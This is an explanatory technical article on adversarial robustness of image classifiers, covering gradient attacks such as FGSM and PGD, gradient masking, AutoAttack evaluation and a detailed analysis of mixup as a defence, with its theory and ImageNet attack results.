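# Mixup, logit pairing and virtual adversarial training as defences against adversarial examples

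## How classifiers are attacked and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model classifies it wrongly. In image classification, the change is usually too small for a person to notice, so the model may label a picture "truck" when it still clearly shows a cat. Mixup, logit pairing and virtual adversarial training are training methods that researchers have proposed, or later tested, as defences. Each ties the model's output on one input to its output on another, in the hope that a model whose outputs change gradually between inputs will be harder to fool.

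Judging whether these defences work depends on measuring robustness, which this field has a poor record of doing. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later attacks bypassed over 50 published defences. Most of those defences came with experiments that seemed to support them.

### Logits, probabilities and losses

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K raw scores, the logits z₁, …, z_K, and predicts the class with the largest one. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

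$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

For example, logits of 5, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change the predicted class, but it makes the probabilities more extreme if the number is above 1 and less extreme if it is below 1.

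Training needs a number that says how wrong the model is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class y:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

If the first class in the example is correct, the loss is about 0.07; if the second is, the loss is about 3.07.

Cross-entropy compares a prediction with a label. Several of the defences need to compare two predictions, and for that they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between probability distributions p and q:

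$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when the distributions p and q agree and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the arguments. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), KL(p‖q) is about 0.37 and KL(q‖p) is about 0.51. When p assigns probability 1 to the correct label, KL(p‖q) reduces to the cross-entropy of q.

### What the attacker may do

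*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) asks that every defence come with a threat model, meaning the attacker's assumed goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, nobody can refute the claim that a model is robust.

An attacker's capability is usually defined by the perturbation budget ε, which caps the size of the change. Most image studies measure size with the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. This is the standard budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the standard is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Units vary between papers, so comparisons need care. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) reports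 budgets on the 0-to-255 scale. Its MNIST budget of 76.5 is equivalent to the standard 0.3, but its CIFAR-10 budget of 16 is twice the standard.

Real attackers have no reason to cap their pixel changes, and Carlini and colleagues concede that a threat model with such a cap poorly matches real threats. They defend it as a minimum test, arguing that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

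Researchers usually assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients. The reasoning comes from cryptography, where a system is not considered secure if its security depends on keeping its design secret.

### One step and many steps

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss. A gradient attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014, does this in a single step:

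$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and L for the loss. Each pixel moves up or down by the full budget, as the gradient indicates. If the loss were linear in the input, this would be the best possible attack within the budget. It is often good enough against a model without defences. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that FGSM reduced the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

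Losses are not linear, so a stronger attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

S is the set of allowed perturbations and α is the step size. The projection Π returns the point to the allowed region, which for the L∞ norm means clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value. A second clip keeps pixel values valid. The attack usually begins at a random point inside the region. A restart is another run from a new random point, and the attack counts as successful on an example if any run succeeds.

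The settings matter. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained MNIST network, at ε = 0.3, with more and more effort:

| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The first row gives clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The other rows give robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under the stated attack. The network is the same in every row, so a robust accuracy reported without its attack settings means very little.

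Both formulas above describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack picks a wrong class t and lowers the loss L(θ, x′, t) instead, by stepping against the gradient. Although the untargeted goal is easier in principle, trying several target classes in turn often finds errors that one untargeted run misses, because lowering the correct class's score and raising another's lead the search along different paths. Targeted evaluation with a single random target has a separate use on ImageNet, a large photographic dataset, where many classes are similar and confusing two breeds of dog may not mean much. It makes a defence look stronger than untargeted evaluation does, so the two kinds of result are not directly comparable.

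### Adversarial training, and why attacks only give upper bounds

If attacks can find the inputs on which a model fails, one remedy is to train on those inputs. Mądry and colleagues stated this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the allowed perturbation δ that increases the loss most, and in the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses parameters that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Adversarial training alternates between the two by running PGD on a batch of examples and then updating the parameters on the perturbed batch. On CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 (on the 0-to-255 scale), so every parameter update required seven extra gradient computations. Penalties that need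 less computation are appealing largely for this reason.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, and the case for using PGD as a substitute is empirical. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several examples and found many separate local maxima with very similar loss values. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. FGSM was inadequate at large budgets, where networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle those examples but had no robustness to PGD.

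The conjecture held up fairly well for the models that they trained and much less well for models trained in other ways. This matters because a model is robust on an input only if it answers correctly for every perturbation in S, and an attack checks only the perturbations it tries. When an attack fails, a successful perturbation may still exist elsewhere in S. The robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack can only lower it. For the same reason, when evaluators combine attacks, an input counts as robust only if it survives all of them, which gives a lower number than quoting the single best attack.

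A classifier's accuracy under one attack can be well above its true robust accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a fast training method with 51.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under a more varied set of attacks.

Certified methods prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction on a given input. The share of inputs with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. Together, the two bounds can confine the true value to a narrow range. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, tested an MNIST model with a verified lower bound of 93.32%. Their attacks left it at 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. Such cases are rare. Useful certificates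 generally require a network designed or trained for the purpose, and they cover only the specific inputs checked. Most of the defences discussed here have only upper bounds.

### Gradient masking

An upper bound on robustness is most misleading when the defence itself makes it loose. This happens with gradient masking, where a model's gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples that still exist nearby. The attack fails and the reported accuracy is high, but a different search method can fool the model as easily as before.

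It can arise from nothing more than the scale of the logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

As the model grows more confident in the correct class, p_y approaches 1, the other probabilities approach 0, and every term of the gradient shrinks. If the logits 5, 2 and 1 are multiplied by a hundred, the second and third probabilities become too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. PGD then cannot move, even though the model makes the same decisions as before. Croce and Hein demonstrated this effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough for PGD to start working. At the original scale, a cross-entropy attack left 79.67% accuracy,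 while an attack with a different loss left 41.16%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one in part. Some defences contained operations with no usable derivative. For these, the attackers ran the model normally in the forward direction and substituted a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Other defences randomised the input or the network, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws to recover a usable direction. For defences with very deep chains of computation, in which gradients explode or vanish, they used a change of variables. One of the nine defences encoded pixel values as strings of ones and zeros, and its reported accuracy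 on CIFAR-10 was 80% when combined with adversarial training. The substitute-gradient attack reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training without the encoding.

Masking leaves traces, and most of the tests for it follow from simple orderings that an honest evaluation ought to respect:

- More steps or more restarts keep lowering the accuracy. Some decline is normal, as in the MNIST table above, but it should level off. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that nothing changes.
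- Attacks that use no gradients do better than attacks that do. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if random search or examples transferred from another model succeed more often, the gradients are misleading.
- A single step beats many steps.
- Random noise within the budget finds errors that PGD missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the attacker's success rate, or an unlimited one does not bring accuracy to zero. At an L∞ budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can honestly beat guessing there.

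A model can pass every check on a robustness checklist and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues describe their own checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and they put more weight on adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs against a particular defence after studying how it works. These attacks take skill and time, and the defence's developers are often best placed to mount them but have an interest in the attacks failing.

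### AutoAttack and its limits

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the classifier as failing on an input if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which removes the choice of step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best value has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), whose basic form is

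$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k \; - \; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Rescaling the logits multiplies top and bottom alike and cancels out, so the scale problem described above cannot arise. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant and tries nine wrong classes in turn.

| Attack | How it searches | Where it is useful | Worst results in the 2020 tests |
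|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | Gradient steps, automatic step size | Randomised defences | Left 89.48% on a model that targeted APGD took to 0% |
| Targeted APGD on DLR | The same search, nine target classes | Models with badly scaled logits; the most reliable of the four | Always within 12 points of the best single attack |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary | Some models with masked gradients | Left 79.28% where Square Attack left 20.44% |
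| Square Attack | Random search using only the model's scores | Masked gradients; best or equal best on all nine MNIST models | Left 71.43% where targeted APGD left 0.53% |

On 49 deterministic models from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the gap exceeded ten percentage points. In the exception, it came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that used 180 restarts. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

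AutoAttack has since become the default. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, uses it to rank models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard also lists the best known robust accuracy for each model, because other attacks sometimes reduce accuracy further. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) have clean accuracy between 82% and 94%, and between 27% and 64% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

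Randomness is the best-documented weak spot. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traces part of the trouble to the code, which accepts a perturbation as successful after one wrong answer even if the model, with its random component redrawn, would usually answer correctly. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a randomised ensemble that kept 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a figure far above anything credible, which its authors themselves put down to gradient masking. The variant of AutoAttack meant for randomised models contains only gradient attacks, so it lacks the component most likely to notice. Adaptive attacks remain the answer here. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, took one randomised defence from 62% to 11% on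 CIFAR-10. (Attackers make mistakes as well: an earlier version of their note had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large, and these are the corrected figures.)

Recent criticisms are milder for deterministic models. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) corrects for rounding errors in the cross-entropy gradient. On one strong CIFAR-10 model, accuracy is 65.95% under its attack and 65.87% under AutoAttack. A corrected cross-entropy attack can thus nearly match the whole AutoAttack ensemble, but this result does not show that the ensemble is badly wrong. The settings used under the name "AutoAttack" also vary. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB and cuts the steps from 100 to 40, which by its own estimate raises scores by about half a percentage point.

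*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) avoids AutoAttack as its main test because nearly every model without adversarial training falls below 10% accuracy under it. At the standard budgets, AutoAttack can show that such a model is not robust, but it is poor at showing whether one training method helped slightly more than another, which is a problem for evaluating the low-compute penalties. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) examines how comparisons between models change as the budget grows, which a score at one fixed ε cannot show.

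### Two kinds of pair

The defences differ most in which two inputs they tie together. Let z(x) be the vector of logits for input x, D some measure of the difference between two outputs, and λ the weight of the penalty. One family couples two different training examples, x_i and x_j:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\, D\big(z(x_i),\, z(x_j)\big), \qquad i \neq j$$

The other couples an example with a perturbed copy of itself:

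$$\mathrm{CE}(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\, D\big(z(x_i),\, z(x_i+\delta_i)\big), \qquad \|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon$$

Clean logit pairing has the first form, with a distance between logits as D. Mixup belongs with it, although it has no separate penalty and instead trains on a weighted average of two examples and of their labels. Adversarial logit pairing, virtual adversarial training and TRADES have the second form, and the last two use a KL divergence as D. The cross-entropy term varies between methods, and some also apply it to the perturbed input.

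Two training photographs typically differ by far more than 8/255 in many of their pixels. A penalty of the first form therefore never evaluates the model inside the region where the attacker searches, and any robustness must come indirectly, from the penalty's effect on the model's general shape. However, it needs no inner maximisation and adds little computation to training. A penalty of the second form acts inside that region, but only at the perturbations that the training procedure finds, so a weak search during training can leave the rest of the region unprotected. In both forms, D is zero for a model that gives the same logits to every input, and only the cross-entropy term prevents this. A small penalty after training is therefore not evidence of robustness by itself.

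One of the nine ICLR 2018 defences, by Na and colleagues, was an early case of the second form. They trained on adversarial examples, many of them made in advance on another network, and added a loss term to keep clean and perturbed logits close. Athalye and colleagues found no masked gradients in the defence and could not push its accuracy below the claimed figure. However, that figure was only 16% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.015, where the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept over 70%.

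## Mixup used on its own

Mixup requires the least computation of these methods and is the least directly designed to resist attacks. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues proposed it in *mixup* (2017) mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary test images, and reported that it also increased resistance to adversarial examples. Their evidence for this resistance came mostly from a one-step attack, and much of the later work aims to explain that result or test whether it holds against attacks with more steps.

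### How mixup builds its training examples

Mixup draws two training examples at random, writes each label as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and averages both the images and the labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$$

Here λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, not the penalty weight of the earlier formulas. The parameter α controls how much the images mix. At α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. A large α pushes λ towards one half, and a small α pushes it towards 0 or 1, so that most mixed images look almost like one of the originals. As α approaches 0, mixup becomes ordinary training. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, values between 0.1 and 0.4 worked best, and large values made the model underfit.

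Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the mixup loss is a weighted sum of two ordinary losses on the same mixed image:

$$\mathrm{CE}(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}) = \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde{x},y_i) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde{x},y_j)$$

For an image that is 70% cat and 30% truck, the loss is lowest when the model gives cat a probability of 0.7 and truck 0.3, and even then it is about 0.61. A more confident model that gives cat 0.99 and truck 0.01 has a loss of about 1.39, although the same prediction on an unmixed cat image would have a loss of only about 0.01.

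Mixup adds almost no computation to training. In practice, the code shuffles a copy of each batch, mixes it with the original and runs one gradient computation as usual.

Mixing the labels matters as much as mixing the images. A small residual network (PreAct ResNet-18) had a CIFAR-10 test error of 5.2% under ordinary training, 5.2% when trained on mixed images with the label of the closer original, and 4.2% with full mixup, using the better of two regularisation settings for each method. On ImageNet, mixup cut the error of the larger ResNet-101 from 22.0% to 20.8%. Most defences against adversarial examples lower clean accuracy, so a method that raised it and also gave some robustness would be attractive.

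### Why straight lines might help

Ordinary training constrains the model's output only at the training images. Between them it can vary sharply, and Zhang, Cisse and colleagues argue that this variation makes adversarial examples possible. Mixup supplies a target at every point on the line from one image to another, with the probability of the first image's class falling steadily from 1 to 0. The researchers also favour this straight-line change because it is about the simplest way to get from one label to the other.

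Two CIFAR-10 networks had the same architecture and training schedule, but only one was trained with mixup. At points between random pairs of images, the mixup network less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image, and its gradients with respect to the input were smaller.

Smaller gradients bear on attacks in the following way. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by about ∇L·δ, and the most that an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can gain is

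$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \nabla L \cdot \delta = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla L\|_1$$

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Halve every entry and a small step does half the damage. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues describe mixup as a penalty on the gradient along the directions to other training points, which they call "the most plausible directions".

The argument has a weak point, because dividing the logits by a constant shrinks their gradients without removing any adversarial examples. A prediction is robust when the gap between the top two logits is large relative to how fast a perturbation can close it. Mixup makes a model less confident by design, so the gradients would shrink somewhat whether or not the model had become harder to fool. The measurements were also taken between images, whereas an attack starts at an image and can move in any direction.

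### The ImageNet attacks

To test mixup's robustness directly, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues trained three ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, two ordinarily and one with mixup. They attacked the networks with FGSM and an iterative version with ten equal steps, which is essentially PGD without the random start. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness steps. In the white-box tests, they attacked each network using its own gradients. In the transfer tests, they built the adversarial examples on one ordinary network and tested them on the other ordinary network and the mixup network.

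| Attack | Top-1 error, ordinary | Top-1 error, mixup | Top-5 error, ordinary | Top-5 error, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 90.7% | 75.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| White-box, ten steps | 99.9% | 99.6% | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| Transferred FGSM | 57.0% | 46.0% | 24.8% | 17.4% |
| Transferred, ten steps | 57.3% | 40.9% | 18.1% | 11.8% |

(Top-5 error counts a mistake only when the correct class is missing from the model's five highest-scoring classes.)

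The claim that mixup is 2.7 times more robust comes from the first row and is a ratio of accuracies. The mixup network classified 24.8% of the attacked images correctly, and the ordinary one 9.3%. Measured by error rate, the improvement is from 90.7% to 75.2%, a reduction of about a sixth. Ratios of small accuracies can make slight improvements look large. By the same arithmetic, mixup would be four times more robust to the ten-step attack, with 0.4% accuracy against 0.1%, although it misclassifies 99.6% of the images. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues do not make that claim. They state that neither model is robust to the ten-step white-box attack, and the top-5 figures for that attack are slightly worse for mixup.

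Both white-box attacks had the same budget, so for nearly every image an adversarial example existed within 4 brightness levels of the original, and FGSM missed about a quarter of them on the mixup network. This doesn't look like gradient masking in the strict sense, because the ten-step attack beat the single-step one and white-box attacks beat transferred ones, as expected in a sound evaluation. The gradients were usable, but a single long step was a poor way to use them.

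Mixup did better in the transfer tests, with 1.25 times the ordinary network's accuracy under FGSM and about 1.4 times under the ten-step attack. But the comparison favours mixup because the network used to build the examples had the same architecture and training recipe as the ordinary target. Networks trained alike tend to share weaknesses, so the mixup network may have done better partly because it was trained differently. Building examples on a second mixup network and trying them on both targets would have separated this effect from any robustness due to mixup itself. The result suggests some protection from an attacker who doesn't know that the model was trained with mixup, which is a much weaker threat than a white-box attacker.

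### A theory of the one-step gain

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?*, sought to explain why mixup helps against FGSM. Their main result is that, when both losses are approximated, a model with a low mixup loss must also have a low loss under small attacks.

The derivation first removes the mixed labels. The weight λ can be treated as the probability that a biased coin picks label y_i over label y_j. Averaged over all pairs, training with mixed labels is then the same as training on the image λx_i + (1 − λ)r with the original label y_i, where r is a random training image and λ now follows a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution, which favours x_i. For α = 1, the average λ is 2/3, so mixup is equivalent to ordinary training in which each image has moved, on average, a third of the way towards a random training image and kept its label.

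The next step is a second-order Taylor expansion in the size of that move. For a two-class problem, let f(x) be the model's single score, y the label (0 or 1) and g_i the predicted probability of class 1 at x_i. The mixup loss is then approximately the ordinary loss plus three terms:

$$\mathcal{R}_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (g_i - y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_r[r - x_i]$$

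$$\mathcal{R}_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i(1-g_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[(r-x_i)(r-x_i)^\top\big]\,\nabla f(x_i)$$

$$\mathcal{R}_3 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (g_i - y_i)\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(r-x_i)^\top \nabla^2 f(x_i)\,(r-x_i)\big]$$

R₁ depends on the slope of the score along the line from each image to the average image. R₂ penalises the squared slope in the directions of other training images, most heavily where the model's prediction is least certain. R₃ depends on the curvature of the score. It is zero for networks built from ReLU units, because these units output either zero or their input unchanged, which makes the score piecewise linear.

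An attack produces similar terms. If the attacker can move an image by a Euclidean distance of η, the worst-case loss is, to second order,

$$\ell + \eta\,|g - y|\,\|\nabla f\|_2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g(1-g)\,\|\nabla f\|_2^2$$

To compare the two, Zhang, Deng and colleagues assume that the average training image is zero, which turns E[r − x_i] into −x_i. They also assume that the model classifies every training image correctly. For a ReLU network without bias terms, the score equals ∇f(x)·x, so each summand of R₁ becomes a positive number:

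$$\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\;|g_i - y_i|\;\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2\;\|x_i\|_2\;|\cos(\nabla f(x_i), x_i)|$$

This matches the attack's middle term exactly, with η equal to E[1 − λ] times the length of the image times the cosine. A similar step shows that R₂ is at least as large as the attack's last term. Taking the worst training image gives one radius for the whole set:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{mix}} = R \cdot c_x \cdot \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda], \qquad R = \min_i |\cos(\nabla f(x_i), x_i)|$$

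The constant c_x sets the scale of the data: every image, with d pixel values, has a Euclidean length of at least c_x√d. The bound covers Euclidean attacks of size up to ε_mix√d. It therefore also covers L∞ attacks of size up to ε_mix, because their Euclidean length is at most ε_mix√d.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues computed R for a toy network with two hidden layers of 50 units, trained on 100 random points in ten dimensions. R rose from 0.0000227 before training to 0.0611 afterwards. For α = 1, E[1 − λ] is 1/3, so the radius after training is 0.0611 × c_x / 3, or about 0.02 c_x, which is 2% of the length of the shortest input the assumption allows. For α = 0.2, E[1 − λ] falls to 1/7 and the radius to less than 0.009 c_x. Using the minimum is pessimistic, because several of the toy points had cosines above 0.8 and so had much larger radii of their own.

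If c_x were 0.25 for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the toy value of R would give a radius of about 1.3/255, compared with a standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The radius for a real image network could easily be smaller, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and two random directions in that many dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 0.018.

### What the bound leaves out

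The result is only approximate because it relies on an expansion that is accurate for small moves, and mixup moves an image by an average of a third of the distance to another image. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained on the exact and the approximate loss and found very similar curves, but they tested only logistic regression and a two-layer network on "two moons", a dataset of points in the plane that form two interlocking half-circles. The loss under attack is also approximated. For a ReLU network, the approximation uses only the slope at the training image, and the slope changes when an attack switches some units on or off. Because both losses are approximated, the theorem does not certify robustness.

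The guarantee also applies to training images that the model already classifies correctly, and its radius, R, depends on the trained model. Nobody can know R before training ends, and if the network's gradient at even one image is perpendicular to that image, R is zero and there is no guarantee. Zhang, Deng and colleagues expect R to grow late in training. Once the model classifies every training image correctly, the loss keeps falling as the scores grow, and each score is the product of the gradient's length, the image's length and the cosine of the angle between them. But a score can also grow through the gradient's length alone. For logistic regression, they prove, under further assumptions about where the best solutions lie, that the radius needn't shrink to zero as the dataset grows.

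A bound on loss also gives only a loose bound on errors. In a two-class problem with equal classes and α = 1, the mixup loss is at least 0.25, because half of all pairs mix the two classes and the minimum loss on those pairs averages 0.5. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69. So even with a perfect fit to the mixed data, the bound would still allow an attacker to fool up to 36% of the training images inside the protected radius.

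The accompanying experiment on a realistic network used only FGSM, on 1,000 test images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The mixup network did better than the ordinary one. Zhang, Deng and colleagues conclude that mixup can help against small attacks, "which tend to be single-step attacks", and leave combining mixup with adversarial training, and its value against multi-step attacks, to future work. But an attack's size is the limit on how far it can change an image, and a multi-step attack can have the same limit as a single-step one. The one-step and ten-step attacks on ImageNet had the same limit, and the ten-step attack succeeded almost every time, so any radius that mixup protected on that network was smaller than 4 brightness levels for nearly all the images.

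### The directions that mixup constrains

The gap between the theory's promise and the ten-step result seems to come more from the direction of mixup's training points than from their distance from the original images. All of the nearby points lie on lines that lead to other photographs. Unlike a penalty on two separate photographs, mixup does put training points close to the originals. With α = 0.2, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues used for ResNet-101 in their accuracy tests, at least 46% of mixed images lie within 4/255 of one of their originals in every pixel. With α = 1, the guaranteed share is only 3%.

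If two photographs differ by 64 brightness steps in a typical pixel, an attack with a budget of 4 steps covers a sixteenth of that distance. If the model's probabilities changed as slowly in every direction as mixup trains them to change between images, the attack would lower the probability of the correct class from 1 to about 0.94, and no prediction would change. In fact, 99.6% of predictions under attack were wrong. The model's probabilities must therefore change far faster in the directions the attacker finds than along the lines between training images.

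This can happen because R₂ multiplies the gradient by a matrix of average differences between images. It therefore penalises a steep slope heavily in directions where images differ a lot, and very little where they hardly differ. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually alike, so the differences between photographs are mostly smooth. A fine, noisy pattern has little weight in the matrix, and a network can be very sensitive to such a pattern with little penalty. The L∞ limit on an attacker is no stricter for a noisy pattern than for a smooth one.

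In *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) derive the classifier that minimises the Mixup loss, rather than approximating the loss, for a model flexible enough to fit anything. At a point x, this classifier outputs an average of the mixed labels from all the line segments between training points that pass through x. If every such segment has one end in class i and x is always nearer to that end, the classifier assigns x to class i.

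A point can therefore keep its class up to half the distance to the nearest other class. In the example of the two photographs, this margin would be 32 brightness steps, eight times the attack budget. But the result covers only points on lines between training examples. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 define about 1.25 billion such lines, which fill no volume in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so an adversarial example will almost never lie on one.

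In two dimensions, by contrast, lines between points cover much of the space, and mixup visibly changes the decision boundary. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the two-moons dataset. Ordinary training separated the half-circles with a nearly straight boundary that depended only on the horizontal coordinate, while mixup produced a boundary that curved between them. Such a picture is not evidence of how robust an image classifier would be.

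They also describe a setting in which mixup changes nothing. For a linear classifier on random Gaussian data with many more dimensions than examples, mixup and ordinary training will, with high probability, produce the same maximum-margin decision boundary, and therefore the same robustness. This limits what can be concluded from the 2020 theory, which also covers linear classifiers, because a bound on the loss under attack can hold for a mixup model that is no more robust than one trained normally.

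Mixup can damage the fit to clean data. Chidambaram and colleagues placed three points on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and put the outer two in one class and the middle point in another. Mixing the outer points produces examples near 1 that are labelled with the outer class. At α = 1 the network gave the outer class a probability of 0.156 at the middle point and classified it correctly, but at α = 32 the probability rose to 0.603 and the network misclassified the point.

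Image data rarely has this problem. Even at α = 1024, where nearly every mixed image is an even blend, training accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stayed within one percentage point of that from ordinary training. Chidambaram and colleagues used a fifth of each dataset to measure how close the blends came to images of any third class. The smallest Euclidean distance was 11.4 on MNIST, 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100. (These values depend on how the pixels are scaled, so they can't be compared directly with a budget such as 8/255.) The distances were large enough for a flexible network to fit both the blends and the originals. The same flexibility lets a network fit the blends, which lie on straight lines between training images, and behave quite differently just off those lines.

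### Stronger attacks and newer variants

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) tested mixup against PGD on ImageNet as a baseline for its own defence. The network was a ResNet-101, and the attacks were targeted, with up to ten steps and budgets of up to 16/255. The mixup network's top-1 accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing among a thousand classes, and its top-5 accuracy was 1.5%. Using targeted attacks, if anything, favoured mixup.

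The same test included label smoothing, which takes a little probability away from the correct class in the training label and spreads it evenly over the others. It mixes no images, yet its accuracy was 1.6% for the top class and 10.0% for the top five. Both methods failed, and a difference of 1.5 percentage points this close to zero is weak evidence of which is better. The result is still some evidence against the idea that interpolating images adds protection beyond that of softer labels. It is harder to tell whether mixup was any worse than ordinary training, because the 0.7% that Kannan and colleagues report for a normally trained network is the worst result over several attacks on a different architecture, InceptionV3.

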